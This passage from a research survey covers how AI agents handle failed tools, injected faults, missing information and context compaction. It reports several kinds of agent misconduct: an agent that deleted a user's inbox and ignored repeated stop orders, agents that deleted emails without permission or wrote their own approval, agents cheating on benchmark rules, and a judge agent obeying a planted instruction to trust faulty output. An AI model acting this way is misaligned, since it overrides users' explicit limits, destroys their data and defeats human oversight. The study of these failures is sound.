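1. It searched the functions and found `function_987`, which takes a manager's first name and returns exactly this information. The plan was a single call.
2. The call failed with the message that the function was unavailable.
3. It turned to `function_986`, which returns the same information but needs the manager's ID number. This gave it a new subgoal, finding Shelley's ID.
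4. It searched for "employee manager id" and found nothing suitable. It briefly considered `function_987` again, then noted that this function was unavailable.
5. It added "first name" to the search and found `function_985`, which looks up an employee's ID by first name.
6. `function_985` returned 205. With that number, `function_986` returned one employee, number 206, with a salary of 8,300.

The agent kept its goal and what it had learned from the failed call. Its first new search did not find the answer, so an agent that gave up after one attempt would have missed it.

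If `function_985` had been unavailable too, it would still have been too early to stop, because the same search listed two other functions that return employee information by first name, and that information might include the ID. If those had failed and a few more searches had turned up nothing, stopping would have been right, because `function_986` can't run without an ID and a guessed ID would return somebody else's staff. The agent should then report that it couldn't find Shelley's ID, which the user may be able to supply. It shouldn't say that there is no way to find the ID, since a few searches can't establish that among 4,450 functions.

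### Detours and dead ends

ToolMaze, a test by Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, varies how many ways there are around a fault. It has 400 tasks that use 270 simulated tools, for instance to look up a price, convert it and email the result. The tasks come in four levels of 100 each:

- C1 is a chain of steps with no substitutes, so a permanent fault makes the task impossible. The agent succeeds by stopping and reporting the problem.
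- C2 has a step or short stretch with a direct substitute, such as a second weather service.
- C3 requires a switch to a different sequence of tools.
- C4 is a longer task with several places where the agent may need a detour.

Zhu and colleagues built each network of tools before writing the user's request, so they could list every valid route. The fault affects only the first alternative the agent tries, so an agent can't avoid it by luck. They ran each task without a fault and with each of four kinds: explicit transient, explicit permanent, silent transient and silent permanent. Only the explicit permanent fault makes a plan visibly impossible to carry out.

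The nine models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without faults they completed between 41.5% and 77% of the tasks. An explicit permanent fault cut Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 77% to 27% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from about 70% to 35%. These averages combine tasks that call for a detour with tasks that call for stopping, and the results for the two are very different:

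| Level | DeepSeek, no fault | DeepSeek, fault | DeepSeek, fault and warning | Claude, no fault | Claude, fault | Claude, fault and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, no way round | 82% | 5% | 39% | 87% | 6% | 21% |
| C2, direct substitute | 74% | 68% | 75% | 81% | 55% | 70% |
| C3, different sequence | 74% | 38% | 41% | 79% | 23% | 35% |
| C4, several detours | 49% | 28% | 32% | 61% | 24% | 32% |

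DeepSeek lost very few of its successes when it could swap one tool for another, but about half of them when it had to change the sequence of steps. Both models almost never stopped correctly when there was no way to continue. In one C1 run, an agent called the later tools even after a permanent error.

The prompt partly explains this. The standard version tells the agent to complete every sub-task and doesn't mention that tools can fail. The "warning" version in the table tells the agent that tools may fail, and to stop and report if no tool can perform a required step. With this version, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on C1 rose from 9% to 60%. Some of the agents that kept going when the task couldn't be completed were evidently able to stop, but hadn't been told that stopping was acceptable.

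The same warning may also make an agent stop too soon. With it, GPT-5.5 recovered from 86% of the explicit permanent faults on C1, where recovery means stopping. On C3, where another route existed, it recovered from only 5%, down from 11% without the warning. DeepSeek and Claude improved on both levels, so the warning doesn't have this effect on every model. GPT-5.5 would still have scored very well on a test made up only of dead ends.

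Zhu and colleagues also measure recovery cost. If the shortest recovery takes four calls and the agent uses eight, the recovery cost is 1 − 4/8, or 50%. They interpret a high average as a sign of many unnecessary calls. However, any run that encounters the fault and then fails is scored as 100%, even if the agent gave up at once. DeepSeek's average recovery cost on C2 was 27%, and it failed 32% of those tasks, so failures alone could account for the whole average.

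Among the six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.85 percentage points in fault-free success but only 4.88 points in recovery. The recovery figure averages all four kinds of fault, including silent ones that nearly every model handled badly, so it doesn't measure replanning alone.

### Repairing part of a plan or planning afresh

An agent can swap one tool and keep most of its plan, or discard the plan and write a new one. A new plan may be better, but it can undo arrangements that were still fine. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods on travel itineraries that had lost a flight, a hotel, an attraction or some combination of these.

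In full replanning, a language model extracts the traveller's requirements and a constraint solver builds a new itinerary, without trying to keep the old one. Hierarchical repair uses no language model. It replaces a small part of the plan around the failed step, then a larger part if that doesn't work. In local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items. Where a method uses a model, the results below are for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

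| Method | Success, one disruption | Success, several at once | Itinerary kept, one disruption | Itinerary kept, several at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 93.0% | 65% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 89.0% | 93% | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 67.0% | 93% | 86% |

Hierarchical repair looks like the best choice for a single disruption, because it succeeded as often as full replanning and changed one booking on average instead of more than six. Full replanning had a small advantage with several disruptions, partly because hierarchical repair ran out of time in 12 of 200 cases. Local editing did worst when a flight, a hotel and an attraction all disappeared together, succeeding in 19 of 50 cases, compared with 46 for full replanning. Local editing also used about 23,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for a single disruption, while full replanning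 used fewer than 1,400. But the solver used for full replanning had no instruction to preserve the old itinerary, so some of the unnecessary changes come from this particular replanner and not from replanning in general.

The single disruptions included 125 cases with no valid solution, where the right response was to refuse. DeepSeek V4 Flash recognised all 125 when editing but only 85 when replanning. Qwen 3.8 Flash recognised only 60 when editing but 123 when replanning. How often an agent correctly refuses therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

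A partial repair also has to change the right part of the plan, which may lie well before the step where the error appeared. *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom* (2026) selects a small group of connected steps that seems to keep the error spreading, and has GPT-4o-mini repair only those steps. This method recovered 62.5% of cases and used 1,389 tokens per success, compared with 10,333 when the model was given the complete plan. Simpler methods that looked only at the failed call or its neighbours often missed the cause.

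Repairing a plan can also change steps that the agent has already carried out. *Plan-and-Patch* (2026) examined failed runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and TextCraft, a crafting game. Agents had used 56% of their tokens in ALFWorld and 82% in TextCraft before the failure, so there was a lot of work to save. Yet only 38% to 40% of the repaired ALFWorld plans were readable by the program and left every completed step unchanged. In TextCraft the figure was 55% or 74%, depending on the type of model. The experiment restarted each repaired plan from the beginning, where such changes do no harm, but an agent in the middle of a real task can't always start over.

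Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, turns these considerations into a mathematical rule. The agent compares three values and picks the highest:

- Repair: *V* − Δ − *c*ᵣ − σ*D*ᵣ
- Replan: *V* − *c*ₚ − σ*D*ₚ
- Stop: *W*

*V* is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is. The two *c* terms are the resources used by repairing and replanning, and the two *D* terms are the numbers of steps each one changes. σ is the loss each change causes to the people or agents who were relying on the old plan. *W* is the value of the alternative to continuing, such as handing the problem to a person.

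Suppose a trip is worth 100, and either repairing the plan or replanning reduces that value by 5. Repairing changes one booking but leaves the traveller with a hotel worth 10 less. Replanning avoids that loss but changes seven bookings. If each change reduces the value by 1, repairing is worth 84 and replanning 88. If each change reduces it by 3, because other people have booked around the same dates, repairing is worth 82 and replanning 74. If a human travel agent could sort out the trip for a net value of 85, the software should replan in the first case and hand over to the human in the second.

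A broken step casts doubt on every step that depends on it, so the shape of the plan matters too. In a chain of 12 steps, a break at a random step means rechecking 6.5 steps on average, including the broken one. If the same 12 steps form three separate chains of four, the average is 2.5. Tewari concludes that agents should switch to replanning sooner when their plans are strictly sequential. These averages are a worst case, though. Qwen 2.5 replaced `function_987` with two smaller functions that produced the same result, so any later step that used that result would have remained valid.

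The basic rule also assumes that replanning finds the best plan available. Agents in both *Hell or High Water* and ToolMaze often missed available routes, so the formula overstates the value of replanning for them. Tewari extends the model with a probability that each method succeeds, which an agent's builders would need to estimate from the agent's own track record.

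## Information that is missing, false or contradictory

An agent with a workable plan can still fail if its information is missing, false or contradictory. The shop's owner may forget to mention refunds, another agent may report a false total, or the request may contradict itself. Jia and colleagues injected all these kinds of fault into their three systems, and more recent experiments have tested whether agents ask a person for missing information.

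### A missing constraint

When the injector removes a constraint from a plan, "Total the March orders, leaving out refunds" might become "Total the March orders". The shorter plan still makes sense, so nothing in it shows that a constraint is missing.

MetaGPT still solved over 90% of the tasks it could solve without the fault. The figure for Camel was only about 67%. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to MetaGPT's shared message pool, where the agent that writes the code can reread the user's request and find the condition about refunds. Camel's two agents pass information back and forth and have no shared record.

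The message pool probably helps, but Camel's 67% is hard to interpret. Under most of the faults, Camel still solved between 60% and 80% of the tasks it had solved without them. Even with a broken call format, which the system repaired every time, the figure was 69% on GPT-5. With missing information, every GPT-5 run was labelled a successful repair, yet a third of the tasks still failed. Some of that loss is probably ordinary variation between runs, since Camel had only one fault-free attempt at each task.

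### A false statement

The injector plants a hallucination in an agent's output by replacing a fact with a false statement, deleting a word like "likely" so that a guess is stated as certain, or adding an invented step to the reasoning. MetaGPT with GPT-5 still solved 45.34% of the tasks it had solved without this fault, compared with 23.29% for MetaGPT with DeepSeek-V3.

Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 checking what it receives against the original task. Suppose the user wants a function that totals orders without refunds, and the injector changes the planning agent's message to say that the total must include refunds. An agent that reads only this message will write a working function that does the wrong thing. If it also reads the user's request, it finds the contradiction and can trust the user's version. DeepSeek-V3 had the same message pool, but according to the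 labels, it corrected the false statement in only 11% of runs, compared with 42% for GPT-5.

This comparison only works for facts that the request mentions. If the false statement is about how a software library rounds numbers, the agent can't check it against the request and has to run the code or read the documentation. That may be one reason even GPT-5 failed more than half its tasks.

In Camel, the stronger model had no advantage. The scores were 61% with GPT-5 and 71% with DeepSeek-V3, which again amounts to about the same number of tasks. Jia and colleagues explain that Camel's false statements mostly come from web pages, so they are closer to bad tool results than to another agent's mistake. If a page wrongly describes a polyester scarf as silk, the agent can't discover the error by reasoning from the shopper's request. It has to look at the page again or find another source.

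A second agent that reviews messages can also catch false statements, but it is only useful if it objects to them. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) put mistakes into agents' messages in six systems. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy with one agent above two others that exchanged messages with each other, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures. Adding an inspector to review and correct messages, and letting agents challenge each other's outputs, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

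### An order to trust another agent

In Table-Critic, a generator produces answers and a judge checks them. To create the blind trust fault, the injector instructs the judge to trust the generator, then plants errors in the generator's reasoning. To recover, the judge has to disregard the added instruction and start a revision.

Table-Critic kept 6.32% of its solved tasks with GPT-5, the stronger model, and 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3. These percentages are consistent with 22 of 348 tasks and 221 of 313. Jia and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 failed because it follows instructions more strictly, and that DeepSeek-V3 did better by accident, through its failure to follow them. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, calls this "capability paradox" the most provocative finding of the experiment.

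The response labels make it possible to test this explanation, at least roughly. The bottom row of this table is simply what remains after the other two:

| What the judge did | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Started a revision | 82% | 14% |
| Judged for itself but fixed nothing | 0% | 30% |
| Accepted the faulty answer | 18% | 56% |

Obedience seems to explain much of the collapse. GPT-5's judge accepted the answer in more than half the runs, although it often started revisions for other faults. It did so in every run with an impossible plan and in 76% of runs with missing information, twice as often as DeepSeek-V3 in the latter case.

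But obedience explains only part of GPT-5's low score. In 30% of runs, GPT-5's judge stayed independent and still didn't correct the error. Revisions also produced a correct answer less often with GPT-5 (44%) than with DeepSeek-V3 (86%). If GPT-5's judge had started a revision in every run where it accepted the answer, with the same 44% success rate, the score would have been about 31%, still far below 70.61%. Jia and colleagues write that the judge accepted the faulty reasoning in about 93.68% of GPT-5's failures, but 93.68% is the share of all tasks that failed for any reason (100 minus 6.32).

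The other two systems, where no affected run succeeded with either model, don't show the same contrast. GPT-5's agents judged independently more often than DeepSeek-V3's in MetaGPT (12% of runs against 2%) but slightly less often in Camel (33% against 40%).

A better test would plant the same errors in the generator's reasoning but leave out the instruction to trust it. If the GPT-5 judge then caught the errors, obedience to that instruction would be the most likely explanation for its earlier failures. Two models are also too few to show that more capable models are generally more vulnerable, and GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 come from different companies and differ in much besides capability.

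False claims can also spread among agents that haven't been told to trust anyone. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), each agent in a group held part of the evidence, and one agent with an important part lied. Some honest agents kept repeating the false evidence after the liar had left, and they could spread an innocent mistake in the same way. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made the groups less certain of the wrong answer but didn't lead them to the right one. It helps to record whether a statement is first-hand or repeated, because when five agents repeat one agent's sales total, there is still only one observation.

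### Two roles in one agent

When an agent's instructions merged two roles, MetaGPT still solved 31.68% of the tasks it had solved before with GPT-5, and 23.97% with DeepSeek-V3. Table-Critic still solved 79.31% with GPT-5 and 91.05% with DeepSeek-V3. Jia and colleagues attribute Table-Critic's results to the critic that checks its answers, but the labels given to the runs suggest that there were few errors for the critic to correct. Table-Critic's agents kept to their original role in almost 90% of runs, and revisions fixed most of the rest. MetaGPT's agents kept to their role in only about 15% of runs.

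In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models pairs of opposing personas with equal authority, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. They then set the models ordinary tasks, like deciding whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. The models raised the conflict in 96% of responses when asked directly whether the two personas were compatible, but didn't mention it in half of their answers to the tasks.

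The most common solution, in 45% of answers, was to follow one persona and drop the other. Another 30% were compromises, but a third of those favoured one persona. A user reading such an answer can't tell that the instructions conflicted. Labels like "Fails to identify conflicting instructions" also call for care, because a model may well identify a conflict when asked, even if its answer didn't mention one.

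### Contradictory and vague requests

The user's own request can be the faulty part. It may contain a contradiction, like the $5 limit on a discount that always exceeds $10, or it may be vague. In an example from Jia and colleagues, "Sort by revenue descending" became "Organize the data appropriately". These faults did severe damage in all three systems:

| System | Contradictory, DeepSeek-V3 | Contradictory, GPT-5 | Vague, DeepSeek-V3 | Vague, GPT-5 |
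|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 14% | 12% | 0% | 2% |
| Camel | 12% | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Table-Critic | 17% | 17% | 22% | 41% |

Agents responded to contradictory requirements by reconciling them, ignoring some or all of them, or trying to correct them. They often guessed when requests were vague. In a third of Table-Critic's runs with DeepSeek-V3 and vague requests, the agents noticed the problem but had no way to ask the user.

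The agents look much better by the labels than by the scores. With GPT-5, Camel's agents were labelled as having resolved the vagueness in 82% of runs, but only 5% of the tasks came out right. Their guesses were probably sensible but different from what the user originally meant. "Organize the data appropriately" could mean sorting by date, by name or by customer, and a careful person would probably get it wrong too. So the low scores mostly reflect missing information, which the user could supply in one sentence but an agent can't reliably recover by reasoning.

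A simpler option is to state the assumption and carry on, which at least lets the user correct it afterwards. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague questions into three kinds: asking for clarification, stating an assumption, and showing no sign of noticing the vagueness.

### What asking gains

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from being able to ask the user questions. They took tasks that agents could usually do, removed one or two details from each request, and tested agents with and without a tool for asking. A language model that knew the original request played the user and answered only questions about the missing details. Agents had three attempts at each task, and the task counted as done if at least one succeeded.

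| Agent and type of task | Complete request | Details missing | Details missing, can ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, tool use | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2, tool use | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| GPT-5.2, software repair | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, software repair | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, software repair | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

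Agents that use the tool gain substantially, but the last two rows show that providing it isn't enough. GPT-5.2 asked the most questions and gained the most overall, but on most tasks it gained less per question than more selective agents. In about a third of the software tasks, agents could reliably work out the missing details themselves, so going ahead without asking was often reasonable.

Vague wording could do more harm than leaving a detail out. Agents often made a confident but wrong assumption about what a phrase like "the file" meant, whereas a detail that was missing entirely was sometimes easier to notice.

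An agent's beliefs about the user's time also affect how often it asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Asking raised its partial-progress score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive, so with the executive it got about two-thirds of the benefit from fewer than half the questions.

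### Why agents don't ask

In many real tasks, the gap only becomes visible once the work has started. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and software tasks built around such gaps. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races but isn't told how short a quick stop is. In another, a question about schools in northern California names schools in the south. Each task has three to five gaps, and the agent can put questions to a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable person. The tool answers questions that target one of the gaps and replies "irrelevant question" to any others.

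In the database task results below, the third column is the share of gaps that the agent asked about successfully, and the last is the share of its questions that were relevant.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
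| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the software tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask for missing information. Trinh and colleagues deliberately made the test hard. They kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent resolves each gap with probability 0.61, independently of the others, it resolves all four gaps in a task with probability 0.61⁴, or about 14%. An agent can therefore ask reasonably good questions and still fail most attempts.

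Asking every question at the start wouldn't solve this. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the request itself.

The models' reasons for not asking also differed. The GPT models rarely detected that anything was missing and went ahead on false beliefs. Claude often detected it, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classified under alignment, it stated in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. In ordinary question answering, *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found a similar gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. Giving models retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask, whether or not the question was ambiguous.

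Agents in everyday use ask questions, at least in software work. In a usage study by Anthropic, the company's agent Claude Code stopped to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupted it, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. This comparison doesn't show whether it asked about the right things.

When an agent asks a question also matters, because some actions can't be undone. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cancelled a flight and only then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. The paper's test has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent can safely carry out one task, while the other contains a reason not to act, such as a missing parameter, an ambiguous action, conflicting constraints or a failed tool. The agent has to complete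 the first and refuse or ask about the second, so an agent that always asks scores zero.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 models scored below 50%. The ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks. This is better evidence about capability than the comparison of GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V3, and it supports the weaker conclusion that more capable models aren't necessarily better or worse at handling bad instructions.

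Telling a model to ask when something is unclear may not be enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training looks more promising. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap in the information, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model missed fewer gaps, asked more relevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, although each of these comparisons used only 30 new tasks.

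## Lost memory and overlong context

An agent can ask about details that nobody gave it, but it is unlikely to ask about an instruction that it followed for an hour and then lost.

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to write a payment reminder for each of 640 unpaid invoices and adds, "Don't send anything until I've read it." The agent has to retain that instruction for hundreds of steps. It can keep the instruction in the context window, in a summary of the earlier conversation, or in a record outside the conversation, such as a file or a database of notes.

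### Three places to keep an instruction

While the owner's message is still in the context window, the model receives its exact words at every step, but they can still lose influence. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, cite earlier findings that models underuse information in the middle of a long context and do worse as the input grows, even when it contains the relevant information.

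Compaction means replacing a nearly full context with a summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Claude Code and Codex among the products that do this. The summary might read "Writing payment reminders, 310 of 640 done, continue with invoice 311". This is accurate and enough for the agent to continue, but it omits the rule about sending. A summary can also distort the rule. For example, "The owner wants to read the reminders" leaves open whether the owner reads them before or after they are sent.

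A separate store can keep the original wording through any number of summaries, but the note helps only if it returns to the context when the agent needs it. *Keep It InMind* (2026) tested this with facts such as a nut allergy. Most memory systems answered a direct request for the fact almost perfectly, even after 38 other sessions. When a question depended on the fact without mentioning it, the fact reached the model's context in only 0.8% to 12% of runs. One system recalled a tree-nut allergy on request and then recommended macarons, which contain almonds. Similarly, the shop's agent might find its note if somebody asked about the rules for sending, but never look for it when it finishes reminder 311.

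Notes can also change when a memory system merges them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, describes "authority collapse", in which the merged note keeps a claim but drops the limits on its use. For example, "The owner approved sending the reminder to Ms Ortiz, this once" could become "The owner approved sending reminders". Authority collapse occurred in 48 of 49 tested combinations of memory system and model. Labeling each memory with its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions.

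### Deleted history in MetaGPT

Jia and colleagues injected memory loss, by deleting messages, and context overflow, by compressing the history too far, only in MetaGPT, the system that writes code. They found several responses to deleted history. If the shop's agent lost the owner's message, they might look like this:

- Recovering it from an outside source: the agent finds the original request in a file and reads the rule again.
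- Reconstructing it: the agent sees 310 finished drafts, none of them sent, and infers that somebody has to approve them. In some systems the normal workflow restores the memory instead.
- Avoiding what is missing: the agent goes on writing drafts, which doesn't require knowing the rule.
- Carrying on unaware: the agent sends the next reminder.

Recovery and reconstruction both count as restoring, although a reconstructed rule is a guess until the agent checks it. The other two responses count as ignoring. In this case, one is harmless and the other breaks the rule.

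When the context is too long, the agent may ask the user for the key information or ignore irrelevant text itself, or the system may filter the text first.

MetaGPT tolerated both lost memory and overlong context well. With DeepSeek-V3, the model's own reasoning repaired 99% of the memory losses it responded to, and the system finished the task in 99% of those runs. With GPT-5, the figures were 96% and 91%. Fixed filtering rules handled every context overflow with both models, and the system then finished 94% of the tasks with DeepSeek-V3 and 91% with GPT-5.

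These figures probably reflect the tasks more than memory. Each task is one programming problem, so an agent can recover much of what it needs from the latest message or the code itself. Filtering can remove clutter but can't restore text the injector has already compressed away, so the tasks apparently didn't need much of that text. Losing an instruction that appears once and governs hundreds of later steps is much harder to recover from.

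### A cleared inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described such a case in February 2026. She ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home. The agent had worked on a test inbox for weeks (Fortune, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, it was archiving old email from some accounts when she gave it another inbox to look at.

1. Yue asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", in the wording that Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog.
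2. The real inbox was far larger than the test one and triggered compaction. Yue says that the agent lost her instruction at this point.
3. The agent started deleting. Her screenshots show commands with comments such as "Keep looping until we clear everything old".
4. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer.

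Fortune reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only that it reportedly attempted to delete emails.

Yue made this diagnosis herself and didn't regard it as complete. When someone on X suggested that the agent had other instructions telling it to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed one, as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Losing the first instruction also doesn't explain why the agent continued after three new messages telling it to stop.

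In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They gave an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens in total, to an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The harness compacted the conversation once it passed 100,000 tokens. The user asked the agent for suggestions and told it not to act until instructed. Wang and colleagues ran the task 20 times up to the summary produced by compaction, then continued each run five separate times, each with a different neutral message such as "Keep going", which gave 100 continuations.

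No agent deleted anything before the summary. Afterwards, agents deleted emails without permission in 30 of the 100 continuations. They did so in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had lost the instruction (37%) and in two of the 25 where it had kept it (8%), which supports Yue's explanation. However, groups of five continuations share a summary, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 100 independent runs.

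When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one of these, the agent wrote its own approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step. The summary may have contributed, because it could change the task as well as omit the rule. In one session, a request for suggestions became a task to delete promotional and spam emails in the summary. Repeating the rule after such a change still leaves the agent with a wrong task description that conflicts with it.

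### What summaries leave out

Wang and colleagues tested how often summaries lose such rules by inserting 15 different instructions into long conversations, research sessions and records of tool use, most about 100,000 tokens long. The instructions included "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and a request for metric units. The summarization methods they tested kept 17% of the instructions on average.

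Two details of the experiment suggest why. The summaries were nearly the same length however long the history was. With one model and prompt, a history of 10,000 tokens produced a summary of 533 tokens, and a history ten times as long produced one of 631. Instructions were also lost more often when they came early, which is where people usually give standing instructions. In the tool-use records, the same model and prompt kept 36% of instructions from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before the summary.

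The 17% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary work. Many of the histories joined separate conversations on similar topics, and Wang and colleagues inserted the same 15 rules whatever the topic, so a summarizer may have been more likely to drop them. They also tested 126 constraints that occurred naturally in software tasks, and the best method kept 28.6% of these.

Salle and colleagues found much better retention in real use. They took 44 coding sessions between people and agents, extracted 269 constraints that the users had given, and checked the next summary for each one. The summaries kept 81%. The losses were very uneven, though:

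| Kind of constraint | Lost in the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Prohibitions such as the owner's "Don't send anything until I've read it" are among the constraints that disappear most often. Salle and colleagues suggest that this happens because a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibition, although it may then do the task incorrectly.

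They also tracked whether three rules survived repeated summarization. The rules come from ProgramBench, a test in which agents rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and they forbid copying the original, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. Although the harness explicitly requested summaries that preserve the user's constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a rule that has been dropped is not restored.

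The first summary thus kept 69% of the rules. If every later summary had kept the same share of what it received, under 3% of the rules would have been left after ten summaries, but 36% were. Some rules evidently survive repeated summarizing, possibly because models differ in how many they drop. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Some of the rise in missing rules over a run could also come from the mix of models, if those that drop the most rules also write the most summaries.

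Losing a rule doesn't necessarily cause an agent to break it. Salle and colleagues saw agents start cheating on ProgramBench before the first summary, when the rules were still in the context. They point out that breaking a rule could even lead to its loss, because an agent that is already breaking a rule has little incentive to restate it.

Whether an agent loses the user's constraints when its context is cut seems to depend on whether the user's instructions are exempt from the cut. Without that protection, shortening the context can be as harmful as rewriting it. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five most recent turns, without rewriting them, almost none of the rules from the first message survived. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes instead that rewriting loses constraints, rather than shortening. It cites a comparison on software tasks in which replacing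 old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarizing and cost less. But Salle and colleagues note that both methods left the original request in the context, so neither could have lost the rules it contained.

### Rebuilding work from files

Agents cope much better with losing their own work from context, provided it is saved on disk. Salle and colleagues ran agents on ProgramBench, PaperBench (reproducing research papers in code) and PostTrainBench (training small language models), and varied how full the context could get before the harness summarized it. At the lowest limit, 160,000 tokens, the GPT models averaged 15 to 28 summaries per run. At 380,000 tokens, the models tested needed two or fewer.

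This made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents could reread the files they had written and continue from there. GPT-5.3-Codex was more affected on PaperBench, where it scored 0.38 with the lowest limit and about 0.60 with limits of 260,000 or more. Its score stayed roughly flat on ProgramBench, where nearly all the state of the work is in files. The samples were small, with three papers, two programs and two runs per setting, and the PostTrainBench results varied too much to support a conclusion.

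Even when rereading works, it takes extra tokens and time. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* describes this in agents that have to rediscover what an aggressive summary removed.

In one version of the experiment, the harness saved the full conversation to a file before each summary and included the file's location in the summary, so that the agent could look up anything it had lost. No model's scores improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had the most to gain, fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on PaperBench. Salle and colleagues measured only task scores here, so the log may still have helped agents follow the rules. But an agent has no reason to search a log of 160,000 tokens unless it suspects that something is missing.

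### Notes that are out of date

A stored note can also be false, often because it is out of date. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) gives the example of a note that records which file defines a program's data loader. If a programmer moves the loader to another file, the note becomes wrong, but a search still ranks it highly and the agent confidently acts on it.

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested how readily models follow such notes. They used four small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and 300 scenarios in which the model had to choose among three actions, such as booking one of three rooms.

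In half the scenarios the stored note was the only source, and the models followed an outdated one 92% to 100% of the time. This isn't very surprising, since they had to choose something. The other 150 scenarios are more informative because the prompt also contained the correct current value, for example from a calendar. Without any stored note, the models chose correctly at least 98% of the time.

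The table shows how often they followed the outdated note instead, first when it was plainly an old note and then when Hu and Ramachandran made it look as current as possible:

| Model size | Followed a plain old note | Followed an old note that looked current |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The larger models ignored an old note when nothing made it look current, but were the most easily misled when it did look current. Dates were a large part of this. The two larger models followed the old note much more often once it was dated at least one day later than the calendar entry. They could read the dates correctly and seem to have used them.

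The fault here is arguably in the date rather than the model, since a careful assistant might well believe a note dated later than the calendar, or at least ask. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* found eight memory-management defects among 385 faults in real agent software, and one of them was similar in that it gave stored memories inconsistent timestamps.

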